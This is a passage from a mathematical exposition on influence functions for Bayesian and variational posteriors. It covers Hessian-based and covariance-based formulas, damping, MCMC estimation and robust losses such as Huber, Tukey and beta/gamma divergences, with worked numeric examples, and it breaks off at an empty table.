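Two published versions of the influence function differ in sign from the one derived here. In their appendix, Futami and colleagues first reach an expression that agrees with direct differentiation, but they reverse the sign of the KL term when they simplify that expression with the optimality condition. The formula in their main text has the same error. For the ten readings, it gives an influence of 9.92 at z = 11 instead of 9.90.

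Zecchin and colleagues study an objective that scores the averaged prediction of several models, and their formula includes ordinary Bayes as a special case. In both the main text and the appendix, they subtract the gradient at z from the average gradient, but the mixed derivative requires the opposite order. This reverses the sign of the influence, so by their formula a stray reading of 11 lowers the posterior mean at a rate of 9.90. The correct expression is −H⁻¹∇[R(q_φ, z) − E R(q_φ, x)], which is positive in this example for readings above the average.

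Neither slip affects whether influence is bounded, because the KL term does not depend on z and reversing a vector does not change its length. Zecchin and colleagues' figure is also unaffected, because it plots only the magnitude of the term that depends on z.

### From parameters to predictions

The predictive density at a new value y depends on the data only through φ. One more use of the chain rule gives the predictive influence:

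$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,p(y)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \nabla_\phi\Big[\int p(y\mid\theta)\,q_\phi(\theta)\,d\theta\Big]^{\top}\mathrm{IF}(z)$$

For the ten readings, the predictive distribution is N(m, 1 + v), and the derivative of its log density with respect to m is (y − m)/1.099. Multiplying by 0.990(z − 1) gives 0.901(z − 1)(y − 0.990), as before. If the posterior variance is fixed at 1, the predictive distribution is wider and the coefficient falls from 0.901 to 0.495.

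Futami and colleagues state the chain rule for the predictive density, but in their experiments they plot the influence on the log-likelihood averaged over the posterior, E_q[log p(y | θ)], which differs from the logarithm of the averaged prediction. For the ten readings, the coefficient for the averaged log-likelihood is 0.990, about 10% larger than 0.901, because the averaged log-likelihood leaves out the extra width that averaging adds to the prediction.

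When ε is finite, extrapolating the prediction directly can give a different result from extrapolating m and v and then computing the prediction. In the call example, the expected number of calls in a new hour is e^{m+v/2} = 2.99, and its influence function is 0.997(z − 3). At z = 12 and ε = 1/11, direct extrapolation gives a rise of 0.815, very close to the true rise of 0.816. Extrapolating m and v first gives 0.937. The direct estimate is closer because the expected count responds almost linearly to the contamination here, whereas m, which is roughly the logarithm of a rate, does not.

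### Computing the derivative for a large model

If φ has a million entries, H has a trillion, which would take about four terabytes to store in single precision. But the influence function requires only the solution s of Hs = g for a known vector g, and we can find s without forming H or its inverse.

The product of H with any vector u is the rate at which the gradient of J changes as φ moves in the direction u. Automatic differentiation can compute this *Hessian-vector product* with only a few times the computation needed for one gradient. The method of *conjugate gradients* then solves Hs = g using only such products. It starts from a guess, computes the remaining error g − Hs, and chooses each new search direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. The method requires H to be positive definite.

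The number of steps depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, called the condition number. The standard bound for reducing the error a thousandfold is about 380 steps when this ratio is 10,000 and about 38 when it is 100.

It also saves work to choose the right vector g. Suppose we want the influence of 50,000 candidate points on the log-likelihood of one test point. Solving a separate system for each candidate would be slow. Because H is symmetric, we can instead let g be the gradient of the test log-likelihood, solve for s once, and obtain the influence of every candidate as

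$$-s^{\top}\,\nabla_\phi\big[R(q_\phi, z) - \mathbb{E}_{P_n}R(q_\phi, x)\big]$$

Each further candidate then costs one gradient and one dot product. With many test points and few candidates, the opposite arrangement is cheaper.

Even this can be too slow for large neural networks. A common alternative, EK-FAC, approximates the Hessian one layer at a time with products of much smaller matrices. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the computation needed to prepare these matrices grows with the cube of the layer width, and that fitting them to more data does not remove the error from the assumed structure. Their method uses sampling instead of inverting the Hessian.

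### Linear response in variational Bayes

Physicists reached the same calculation by another route, under the name *linear response*. Giordano and colleagues multiply the exact posterior by exp{ρ(θ, α)}, where α sets the size of a perturbation, and ask how the average of a function g(θ) changes under the variational approximation. Their answer is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_q[g(\theta)]}{d\alpha} = \nabla_\phi\mathbb{E}_q[g]^{\top}\,H_{\mathrm{KL}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\alpha}\Big]$$

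where H_KL is the Hessian of the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Contamination with a loss ℓ that is linear in q is the case α = ε and ρ = −ελ[ℓ(θ, z) − E ℓ(θ, x)]. Substituting this ρ gives the chain-rule formula above, since H_KL is λH.

Their main purpose was to correct the uncertainty estimates of *mean-field* approximations, which treat the parameters as independent. Suppose the exact posterior is a normal distribution over two parameters, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best mean-field approximation has the right means, but its variances are 0.19 and its covariance is zero. If we tilt the exact posterior by exp(αθ₁), the mean of θ₁ changes with α at a rate of 1, which equals its variance, and the mean of θ₂ changes at a rate of 0.9, which equals the covariance. The mean-field means change at the same rates, so linear response recovers the correct variance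 and covariance from their derivatives. In experiments by Giordano and colleagues, these estimates closely matched those from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method, and could be ten times as fast.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes* (2015), writes the optimum as a fixed-point equation, in which the parameters equal a function of themselves. Differentiating this equation also uses the implicit function theorem. *Covariance Matrices and Influence Scores for Mean Field Variational Bayes* (2015) applies linear response to individual data points, but changes a point's value instead of its weight. In the example with ten readings, raising any one by 1 raises the posterior mean by 1/10.1, or about 0.099. Futami and colleagues say they were the first to derive influence functions of variational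 inference for data contamination.

All these derivatives describe the variational approximation. *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes* (2015) explains, for changes to the prior, that the derivative is exact for the variational posterior but reflects the true posterior only as far as the variational means are accurate. The means must stay accurate as the perturbation grows, because they could match the true means before the perturbation and still change at a different rate. Giordano and colleagues know of no practical way to check this except to also run a slower, more accurate method.

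Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2016), in *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes*, also contaminate the prior, and find that the slope at zero can greatly overstate the effect of replacing one prior with another. Replacing the N(0, 10) prior for the ten readings with N(1, 0.1) moves the posterior mean by only 0.0099, but the slope at zero is 0.0739. The slope is 7.5 times the actual shift, and the readings are 7.5 times as probable under the new prior as under the old one. A little weight on the new prior is enough for it to dominate the posterior, and adding more then has hardly any effect.

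### Singular Hessians

A Hessian is singular if the objective has no curvature in some direction. This can be harmless. For example, suppose we write the posterior mean of the ten readings as a + b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the objective, so H has no inverse and the influences on a and b separately are not unique. But the influence on their sum is still 0.990(z − 1).

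The usual replacement for the inverse is the *pseudoinverse*, H⁺, which inverts H in the curved directions and returns zero in the flat ones. Here it splits the movement equally, so each number moves by 0.495(z − 1). But as *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* explains, the pseudoinverse solves the equation exactly only if the gradient has no component in a flat direction.

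The regression with the unused second feature violates this condition if we remove the prior. If the contaminating example has a first feature of 0, a second feature of 1 and a response of 5, it alone determines the second coefficient, whose best value is 5 for every positive ε. The pseudoinverse gives an influence of zero, but the true slope at ε = 0 is infinite. With the prior, the Hessian is invertible and the influence is 500, but extrapolating to ε = 1/11 gives a shift of 45.5, while the actual shift is 4.50. The extrapolation is too large because the derivative omits the curvature that the new example adds, which at this ε is about nine times that of the prior.

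Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove a more encouraging result for neural networks in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They differentiate through every step of training (*unrolled differentiation*). Under assumptions that include no push in the flat directions and a shrinking step size, this derivative converges to the pseudoinverse formula plus some component in the flat directions. The loss need not be convex or have a single minimum. On a regression task using data on concrete, the outputs they measured hardly depended on the flat directions, so omitting that component did little harm.

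### Training stopped early

The theorem describes how a minimum moves, but software often stops before reaching one. If we fit the mean of the ten readings by gradient descent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the fitted mean after ten steps is 0.649, compared with its value at the minimum, 0.990. Differentiating through those ten steps gives an influence of 6.49 for a stray reading of 11, because the reading has had only part of its eventual effect. After 50 steps, the influence is 9.85.

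The two forms of the influence function also no longer agree at the ten-step solution, because the optimality condition that connects them does not hold there. The form with the average loss gradient gives 9.90, and the form with the prior penalty gives 10.24. If the two forms give noticeably different answers for a fitted model, the optimisation has probably not converged.

On the concrete data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correlation between the unrolled and Hessian-based estimates rose to about 90% late in training. Smaller training steps gave better agreement.

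*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that early stopping can also leave negative curvature in some directions. The formula then describes how a nearby saddle point or maximum moves, although training would move away from that point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the unrolled derivative diverges at a saddle point, because the smallest change to the data can alter where training ends.

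*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* recommends replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding a small positive multiple of the identity makes it invertible. These changes make the calculation stable, but the result is no longer the exact derivative of the original objective's minimiser.

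### Several minima

The theorem guarantees a unique solution only near the starting solution, so Kreer and colleagues describe the classical influence function as local to a choice of trained parameters. If the objective has several minima, each has its own derivative.

A simple objective with two minima shows how misleading this can be:

$$J_\varepsilon(\phi) = \tfrac14(\phi^2-1)^2 - (0.02-\varepsilon)\,\phi$$

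Without contamination, the objective is lowest at φ = 1.01 and has a slightly higher minimum near −0.99. The derivative of the lowest point's location with respect to ε is −0.486, so we expect it to move to about 0.995 at ε = 0.03. That minimum does move there, but once ε passes 0.02 the left minimum is lower, and at ε = 0.03 the best solution is at −1.005. The derivative correctly describes how the original minimum moves, but it can't be used to predict the switch to the other one.

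The same can happen when a normal family approximates a posterior with two separate peaks. If the optimisation restarts from the old solution, the derivative should describe a small change well. If it restarts from a random point, the new solution may lie on another branch, even when the data are unchanged. For neural networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the outcome of training as a distribution over possible runs. They apply the derivative to each run's solution and compare the resulting distributions.

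### What damping changes

The usual remedy for a singular or nearly singular Hessian is *damping*, which replaces H with H + cI, where c is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. Kreer and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty centred at the trained parameters. With our averaged objective, the penalty is (c/2)‖φ − φ*‖². Its gradient at φ* is zero, so the trained solution remains a stationary point, but the penalty raises the objective everywhere else. The damped formula is therefore the exact influence function of the penalised objective, provided that H + cI is positive definite.

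Damping has little effect in directions with much more curvature than c, and greatly reduces the movement in flatter ones. With c = 0.1, the influence of a stray reading of 11 on the mean of the ten readings falls from 9.90, which was correct, to 9.01. In the regression with the unused feature, the influence falls from 500 to 45.5. Extrapolating to ε = 1/11 then gives a shift of 4.13. This is close to the true 4.50 because a damping of 0.1 happens to be about as large as the curvature that the new example adds. With c = 1, the estimated shift would be 0.45.

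Since c changes the influence much more along some directions than others, it can also change which training points appear most influential. It cannot make an unbounded influence bounded, because H + cI does not depend on z.

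## When is the influence simply a covariance under the posterior?

For a Gibbs posterior, the influence is a covariance. The posterior is the prior times exp{−λE_P[ℓ(θ, x)]}, divided by a normalizing constant Z, and differentiating this formula gives the covariance without inverting a matrix. Restricted posteriors need a Hessian because they usually have no formula to differentiate.

### Differentiating the density

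With contaminated data, the log of the posterior density is

$$\log q_\varepsilon(\theta) = \log\pi(\theta) - \lambda(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell(\theta,x)] - \lambda\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta,z) - \log Z_\varepsilon$$

Let g(z, θ) = E_{P_n}[ℓ(θ, x)] − ℓ(θ, z), the average training loss of θ minus its loss at z. It is high for parameter values that fit z well compared with how they fit the training data. The two loss terms together have the derivative λg(z, θ). The constant Z_ε changes too, since the total probability must stay at one, and the derivative of its log is λE_q[g(z, θ)]. Multiplying the derivative of the log density by the density gives the posterior influence function:

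$$\mathrm{PIF}(z,\theta) = \lambda\,q(\theta)\,\big(g(z,\theta) - \mathbb{E}_q[g(z,\theta)]\big)$$

Marusic and colleagues derive this formula for general losses, with n in place of λ. For the ten readings, the θ² terms cancel, so g is (z − 1)θ plus a constant. The formula then gives 10(z − 1)(θ − 0.990)q(θ), as before.

### The covariance identity

Now take any function f(θ), multiply the posterior influence function by it and integrate:

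$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\varepsilon}[f(\theta)]\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_q\big(f(\theta),\,g(z,\theta)\big)$$

The average of f rises if parameter values with high f tend to fit z relatively well. For f(θ) = θ and a stray reading of 11, the covariance is 10 times the posterior variance, so the influence is 10 × 10 × 0.0990 = 9.90.

Giordano and colleagues list versions of the identity going back to 1986, and Kreer and colleagues call it a standard result from statistical physics. Its main technical condition is that the derivative can be moved inside the integral. This holds if integrable functions bound the perturbed density and its derivative, with and without the factor f.

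Much of this literature upweights a point instead of contaminating the data. The derivative with respect to the point's weight is then Cov_q(f, log p(z | θ)), with no average training loss term. For the ten readings and z = 11 this is 0.991, the upweighting slope found earlier. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) also uses a centred version, which subtracts the average of these covariances over the training points. Centring makes little difference when the prior is weak. Here the average is 0.00098, due to the prior's slight pull, and subtracting it and multiplying by 10 gives 9.90 again.

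Differentiating a second time gives λ² times a third-order cumulant, which is the posterior average of (f − f̄)(g − ḡ)², where f̄ and ḡ are the posterior means of f and g. For the posterior average of θ², the resulting second-order term is the 0.81 missing from the earlier first-order approximation.

The influence on the posterior variance of f is also a covariance, λCov_q((f − E_q f)², g). It is zero for the ten readings because their posterior is symmetric and g is linear in θ.

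### Two ways to score a prediction

Setting f(θ) = p(y | θ) gives the influence on the predictive density at y. To get the influence on the log of that density, divide by the density itself:

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log p_\varepsilon(y)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = \frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_q\big(p(y\mid\theta),\,g(z,\theta)\big)}{p(y)}$$

Setting f(θ) = log p(y | θ) instead gives the influence on the expected log-likelihood, which is the average of the models' individual scores. For the ten readings, the two influences differed by only 10%, because the posterior is narrow and all plausible values of θ give similar predictions.

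The two influences can even have opposite signs. Suppose the posterior gives probability 1/3 to each of three models, which assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 to a test outcome. Contamination moves one percentage point of posterior probability from the first model to the second, and another from the third to the second. The averaged prediction falls from 0.2003 to 0.1973, so its log falls by 0.015. But the posterior average of the log-likelihoods rises by 0.030, mainly because the third model, whose log-likelihood is very low, has lost probability. That loss barely affects the averaged prediction, since the third model gives the outcome almost no probability. The first formula is therefore the right one for measuring how contamination changes the actual prediction.

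### The classical formula as the leading term

In the classical influence function, an inverse Hessian stands where the posterior covariance stands here. Kreer and colleagues connect the two by approximating the posterior with a normal distribution centred at the best-fitting parameters. In the notation used here, its covariance matrix is H⁻¹/λ, where H is the Hessian of the averaged objective with respect to θ. They then expand f and the loss in Taylor series around the centre. The linear terms contribute

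$$\lambda\,\nabla f^{\top}\,\frac{H^{-1}}{\lambda}\,\nabla g = -\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\ell(\theta,z)-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\ell(\theta,x)\big]$$

which is the classical formula. Products of a linear and a quadratic term average to zero by symmetry. The quadratic terms contribute (1/2λ) tr(F H⁻¹ G H⁻¹), where F and G are the Hessians of f and g, so their contribution shrinks as λ grows.

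In the call-count example, if the prior on θ, the log of the hourly rate, is flat, then the rate has a gamma posterior and we can compute every quantity exactly. For ten hours with an average of 3 calls, the posterior variance of θ is 0.0339, and the exact influence on its mean is 0.3390(z − 3). The classical formula at the single best value of θ gives 0.3333(z − 3), which is 1.7% too small. The Hessian formula for a normal variational posterior gives 0.3389(z − 3), since it also accounts for the change in width. With a thousand hours of data, the classical formula is only 0.02% too small.

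The 1.7% difference comes from the skew of the posterior, which a normal approximation leaves out. In this example f and g are both linear in θ, so the quadratic and higher terms in the series are all zero and can't explain the difference. The trace term is therefore only part of the correction at its order.

Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, give a more careful proof for models with a fixed number of parameters. It shows that the error is small enough across the whole data set, even if the model is wrong. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the best-fitting parameter value be unique and that the Hessian there be positive definite.

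### When the Hessian has no inverse

The covariance does not require an invertible Hessian. The minimiser of the earlier objective, φ⁴/4 − εφ, moves with infinite slope at ε = 0. If this objective is the averaged loss of a Gibbs posterior with a flat prior and λ = 10, the posterior variance at ε = 0 is 0.214, so the posterior mean moves at a rate of 10 × 0.214 = 2.14. Extrapolating linearly to ε = 1/11 gives a shift in the mean of 0.194, and the true shift is 0.190. The minimiser moves by 0.450.

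The finite and infinite rates describe different learned quantities, so the finite one doesn't correct the infinite one. As λ grows, the posterior narrows around the minimiser and the influence on the mean grows like √λ, which is consistent with an infinite slope in the limit. But the finite rate is the right one for a method that predicts by averaging over the posterior.

The covariance formula still requires the posterior to exist. In the regression whose second feature is always zero, the data do not constrain the second coefficient, so without a prior its "posterior" would be spread evenly over the whole number line, which is not a probability distribution. With the N(0, 10) prior, the covariance formula gives an influence of 500 for the example used earlier, the same as the Hessian formula.

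For neural networks, Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a normal distribution centred at the trained weights and estimate the covariance by sampling weights near them. The leading term of this covariance is the classical influence formula with damping, where the damping constant is the strength of the prior.

### Objectives outside the formula

The derivation used the Gibbs form, which requires a KL penalty, a loss linear in q and a search over all distributions. If any of these is missing, the derivative is generally not the covariance under the learned q.

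Restricted families are the most common exception. Giordano and colleagues warn that under a mean-field approximation, a naive covariance can wrongly imply that changing the prior on one parameter has no effect on another. The same error arises for changes to the data. In the earlier example of two correlated parameters, the mean-field covariances are 0.19 and zero, whereas the Hessian formula gave the correct rates of 1 and 0.9. The Hessian formula is therefore the right choice for any restricted family.

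With a *different divergence*, the influence may be a covariance under another distribution. For example, suppose the penalty is the χ² divergence, ∫(q − π)²/π dθ. Minimising the objective gives

$$q(\theta) = \pi(\theta)\Big[1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,x)]\Big)\Big]$$

as long as the bracket stays positive. The posterior is now linear in the loss, so the influence on the average of f is (λ/2)Cov_π(f, g), a covariance under the prior. The KL divergence is special in that the weighting distribution is the posterior itself, which is the one that a sampler produces.

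If the loss is nonlinear in q, as when it scores the prediction averaged over q, the effective loss of each parameter value depends on the rest of the posterior. Contamination changes q, which changes these effective losses, which changes q again. The derivative has to include this feedback, which a single covariance omits.

### Medians and other quantiles

A posterior quantile isn't the average of any fixed function, so the covariance identity doesn't apply to it directly. Marusic and colleagues return to the implicit function theorem. The τ-quantile T is the value at which the posterior probability below T equals τ. Contamination changes the probability below the old T, and T must move to restore the balance. This gives

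$$\mathrm{IF}(z;T) = -\frac{\int_{-\infty}^{T}\mathrm{PIF}(z,\theta)\,d\theta}{q(T)}$$

The numerator is itself a covariance, λCov_q(1{θ ≤ T}, g), where the indicator 1{θ ≤ T} is one below the quantile and zero above it. For the ten readings, the numerator is −0.990(z − 1)q(T), so q(T) cancels and every quantile moves at the rate found earlier.

The density in the denominator matters more if the posterior has a gap. Suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of two normals centered at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1. The median is 0, where the density is practically zero, so its influence function is very large and the median is much less stable than the mean. If contamination moves one percentage point of probability from the left component to the right, the mean rises from 0 to 0.02, but the median jumps to 0.79.

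### A bounded change in density and an unbounded change in the mean

The regression with the unused feature can show how the influence on the mean may grow without limit even though the posterior influence function is bounded. Replace the squared error with the absolute error, whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, and give the second coefficient a Student t prior with two degrees of freedom. This prior has a mean but infinite variance. Since the training data say nothing about the coefficient, its posterior is the same as its prior. Now contaminate with an example that has a first feature of 0, a second feature of 1 and a response of z. With λ = 10, the posterior influence function is never larger than 6 in size. The covariance integral does not converge absolutely, but we can differentiate the mean directly, which gives an influence of 20 arcsinh(z/√2):

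| Response z | Influence on the mean of the second coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 283 |

The growth is slow but never stops. Marusic and colleagues rule it out by also requiring the prior to have a finite second moment, which this one lacks.

### Estimating the covariance from posterior samples

Most posteriors have no closed-form covariance, but we can estimate it from MCMC draws θ₁, …, θ_S. We compute f and g at each draw, take their sample covariance and multiply by λ. This requires only the loss of each draw at z and on the training set, and we can reuse the same draws for every candidate point and every f. According to Giordano and colleagues, we get an identical estimate if we reweight the draws to match the changed posterior (*importance sampling*) and differentiate the weights.

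Sampling error depends strongly on how closely f and g vary together. If they are roughly jointly normal with correlation ρ and the draws are independent, the relative standard error of the covariance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 1/\rho^2}{S}}$$

For the mean of the ten readings, ρ is 1, and 2,000 draws give an estimate of 9.90 with a standard error of 0.31. If ρ were 0.05, the standard error from 2,000 draws would be 45% of the true value, and reducing it to 3% would take about 400,000 draws. In a model with many parameters, most points probably correlate only weakly with any one prediction, so a ranking of small influences can be mostly noise.

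MCMC draws are also correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. Giordano and Broderick measure the resulting error by cutting the chain into blocks much longer than its mixing time, resampling the blocks and recomputing the estimate. This *block bootstrap* requires no new draws.

*Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) uses the covariances to check whether dropping a small group of points could reverse a conclusion. One of its data sets has 16,560 observations, so there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to drop 0.1% of them. Trying them all would take about 10⁴⁸ years at one minute per MCMC run. To first order, the effects of dropped points add up, so one run is enough to find the group with the largest predicted effect. The paper also uses a form of bootstrap to measure the sampling error. The predictions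 were accurate for linear regression but had mixed success for hierarchical models, in which groups of observations have their own parameters.

If f is the log-likelihood of another training point, the covariances form an n × n matrix, which Iba calls W. Each entry gives the effect of upweighting one point on the log-likelihood of another. The matrix is symmetric, so any two points affect each other equally. It often has only a few large eigenvalues. For the ten readings, every log-likelihood is a combination of θ and θ², so W has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors changes the influence of any point on f by at most the posterior standard deviation of f times the square root of the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

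### The Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife

Giordano and Broderick developed their method to measure how much a posterior mean would vary if someone collected the data again. They compute an *influence score*, n·Cov_q(f, log p(x_i | θ)), for every training point, then divide the variance of these scores by n to estimate the variance of the posterior mean across data sets.

The estimate remains useful if the model is wrong. Suppose the ten readings have a noise variance of 4, but the model assumes 1. The posterior variance is still 0.099, but the posterior mean would have a variance of 0.392 across repeated sets of readings. The influence scores can reflect this larger variance because they depend on the actual spread of the readings. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (2024) applies the same method to regressions that predict a quantile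 of the response.

Giordano and Broderick tested it on 56 regression models from a statistics textbook, comparing 768 variances and covariances with those from a bootstrap that refitted each model 200 times. Their method took 58 minutes in total, including the original sampling, while the bootstrap took about 267 hours. For data sets larger than the median of 240 observations, the two methods gave similar results for regression coefficients. On smaller data sets, they often differed by more than sampling error could explain. Since the test compares the spread of all the scores together, it provides little evidence about the accuracy of any single point's influence.

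The method is less reliable when the number of parameters grows with the data. Giordano and Broderick simulated counts of an animal at many sites, each with its own baseline. With an average of one count per site, the method underestimated the true variance however many sites they added. With ten per site, it did about as well as the bootstrap. The covariance is the exact first derivative in both cases, but a site's baseline stays uncertain if the site has only one count. This uncertainty keeps the second-order terms from vanishing as the data set grows, which makes linear extrapolation from the derivative unreliable.

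## When is the influence of a single point bounded?

Both formulas for the influence, the posterior covariance and the one with the inverse Hessian, depend on the location z only through the loss at z. Under squared error, the difference in loss between two values of θ grows without limit as z moves further out, so one stray point can move the posterior any distance. Under some other losses, this difference levels off. Marusic and colleagues turn this distinction into a criterion for Gibbs posteriors, based on the score function ψ(z, θ), the gradient of a point's loss with respect to θ.

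### A bounded score

Suppose the score never exceeds B in size, for any z and any θ. Moving θ away from zero then changes the loss of any point by at most B|θ|. The function g(z, θ) in the covariance formula is the average training loss minus the loss at z, so it changes by at most 2B|θ|. Putting this limit into the posterior influence function gives

$$|\mathrm{PIF}(z,\theta)| \le 2B\lambda\, q(\theta)\big(|\theta| + \mathbb{E}_q|\theta'|\big)$$

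The right side no longer depends on the location z, but keeping it finite requires a posterior with thin enough tails. The theorem therefore assumes that the loss is bounded below and the prior density is bounded above. It also assumes that either the loss is convex in θ and rises to infinity as |θ| grows, or |θ| has a finite mean under the prior and π(θ)|θ| is bounded. In the first case, the loss alone makes the tails thin enough, so the prior can even be flat over the whole number line.

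Marusic and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the loss is convex in θ and the score goes to ±∞ as z does, the posterior influence function is unbounded for every prior that leaves any uncertainty about θ. Squared error, whose score is θ − z, is one example.

Under squared error, changing the prior or the temperature doesn't bound the influence. Reducing the prior variance from 10 to 0.1 lowers the influence on the mean of the ten readings from 0.990(z − 1) to 0.5(z − 1), which is still unbounded. Halving λ to 5 with the prior variance kept at 10 lowers it only to 0.980(z − 1). Bharti and colleagues make the same point about lowering the learning rate, which discounts good and bad observations equally.

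A bounded score and a finite first moment are enough to bound the influence on posterior quantiles. As the last section showed, bounding the influence on the posterior mean can require more, such as a prior with a finite second moment.

### Huber loss and random weights

The *Huber loss* is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$\rho_c(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2, & |r| \le c \\ c|r| - \tfrac12 c^2, & |r| > c \end{cases}$$

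where r = z − θ is the residual. Its score never exceeds c, and it is convex, so the influence is bounded even with a flat prior. Suppose the ten readings all lie close to 1 and c is 1.345. At nearly every plausible θ the clean readings then fall in the quadratic part, and the posterior is practically the same as before. But the influence of a stray reading of 11 on the mean falls from 9.90 to 1.32, and it is still 1.32 for a reading of 101 or 1,001.

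A robust loss can also help when no data are corrupt but the model is wrong. Marusic and colleagues drew 2,000 points from three skewed clusters and fitted a mixture of symmetric Gaussian components. The Huber loss gave three clusters, whereas the standard likelihood gave five because the fit used extra components to cover the long tails.

In regression, however, the Huber loss protects against only some bad points. An example with a huge input can still have unlimited influence, because the gradient with respect to a coefficient is the score of the residual times the input.

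Yixin Wang and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2017. They raise each point's likelihood to its own random power α, put a gamma prior on these powers, and infer them along with θ. Marusic and colleagues show that this also produces a Gibbs posterior. If the prior on α has shape a and rate b, averaging over α turns a point's log loss ℓ into

$$a \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{\ell}{b}\Big)$$

with score aψ/(b + ℓ). So each point's original score is divided by b plus its own loss. For normal noise, the score grows in proportion to the residual and the loss in proportion to its square, so the ratio goes to zero for distant points. With a = 1 the result behaves like a Cauchy likelihood, a well-known robust choice.

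Taking the logarithm of a loss bounds a single point's influence only if the loss does not grow too fast. For a model whose log loss is exp((x − θ)²), the logarithm is still roughly quadratic, and Marusic and colleagues show that a point's influence on the reweighted posterior is unbounded.

### The prior's role when the loss is not convex

Statisticians call a score that shrinks back towards zero *redescending*. The corresponding loss can't be convex, because the slope of a convex loss never shrinks as the residual grows. The theorem then relies on the prior to control the posterior's tails. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. With ten readings and Cauchy-type losses, the tails are thin enough even if the prior is flat.

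*Tukey's biweight loss* does need a suitable prior. It resembles squared error near zero and becomes constant beyond a threshold k, so a point further away than k has no influence. Because the loss stops growing, exp(−loss) doesn't fall to zero as θ moves away, and with a flat prior the posterior has infinite total probability. In *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, Gagnon and Desgagné (2026) observe that no probability density can have constant tails, so no likelihood in traditional Bayesian inference matches Tukey's loss. They recommend using the loss in a generalised posterior with a proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is one.

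The example is an experiment on how the time rats take to cross a box depends on the number of electric shocks. A normal model gives a slope of −0.61 (95% interval −0.85 to −0.38). The generalised posterior with Tukey's loss gives −0.41 (−0.49 to −0.34), close to what the normal model gives without the outliers. The outliers still influenced a proper model with extremely heavy tails, although a Student t model with about one degree of freedom did as well as Tukey's loss.

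Gagnon and Desgagné warn that a proper prior may conflict with the data. With a bounded loss, the prior can then override the data entirely. In the version of Tukey's loss that matches squared error near zero, the usual k of 4.685 limits each point's loss to 3.66, so the total loss from ten readings is at most 36.6. If all ten lie near 50 and the prior is still N(0, 10), moving θ from zero to 50 raises the prior's negative log density by 125 but lowers the data's loss by at most 36.6. The posterior therefore stays near zero, as if all ten readings were outliers, whereas ordinary Bayes would give a posterior mean of 49.5.

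### Weighting each score by the point's probability

The β- and γ-divergences measure the mismatch between the data and a model, as the KL divergence does, but discount points that the model finds improbable. Futami and colleagues put them in the data term of the regularised objective and keep the KL penalty for the prior. The β loss of a point x is

$$\ell_\beta(x,\theta) = -\frac{\beta+1}{\beta}\,p(x\mid\theta)^\beta + \int p(x'\mid\theta)^{1+\beta}\,dx'$$

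To see how it works, differentiate it with respect to θ:

$$\psi_\beta(x,\theta) = -(\beta+1)\Big[p(x\mid\theta)^\beta\,\nabla\log p(x\mid\theta) - \int p(x'\mid\theta)^{1+\beta}\,\nabla\log p(x'\mid\theta)\,dx'\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary score multiplied by p^β. With β = 0.5, a point whose density under the model is a million times lower than another's gets a thousandth of the weight. The integral does not depend on x and corrects the average score to zero when the data come from the model. As β goes to zero, every weight goes to one and the loss approaches the log loss. The log_t loss also weights scores by a power of the probability, p^{1−t}.

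The γ loss divides by a correction instead of adding one:

$$\ell_\gamma(x,\theta) = -\frac{\gamma+1}{\gamma}\,\frac{p(x\mid\theta)^\gamma}{\big\{\int p(x'\mid\theta)^{1+\gamma}dx'\big\}^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}}$$

The γ loss multiplies both the score and the correction by the weight p^γ. A very distant point therefore contributes nothing, whereas under the β loss it still contributes the correction.

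For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the correction is zero and the two losses differ only by a constant factor. They differ more when the variance is unknown. Suppose the clean data have variance 1 and 20% of the data are very distant outliers. The β loss with β = 0.5 then gives a best-fitting variance of 1.18, which rises to 1.58 with 40% outliers. The γ loss gives 1 in both cases. Futami and colleagues use a result by Fujisawa and Eguchi to show that fitting contaminated data with the γ loss is nearly equivalent to fitting the clean data, provided that the outliers have very low probability under the clean distribution. Unlike an influence-function argument, this result doesn't require the contaminated fraction to be small.

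The following table compares the size of the score at different residuals when the noise is normal with variance 1. The random weights have a gamma prior with a = b = 5, so their prior mean is 1.

| Loss | Residual 1 | Residual 3 | Residual 10 | Residual 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
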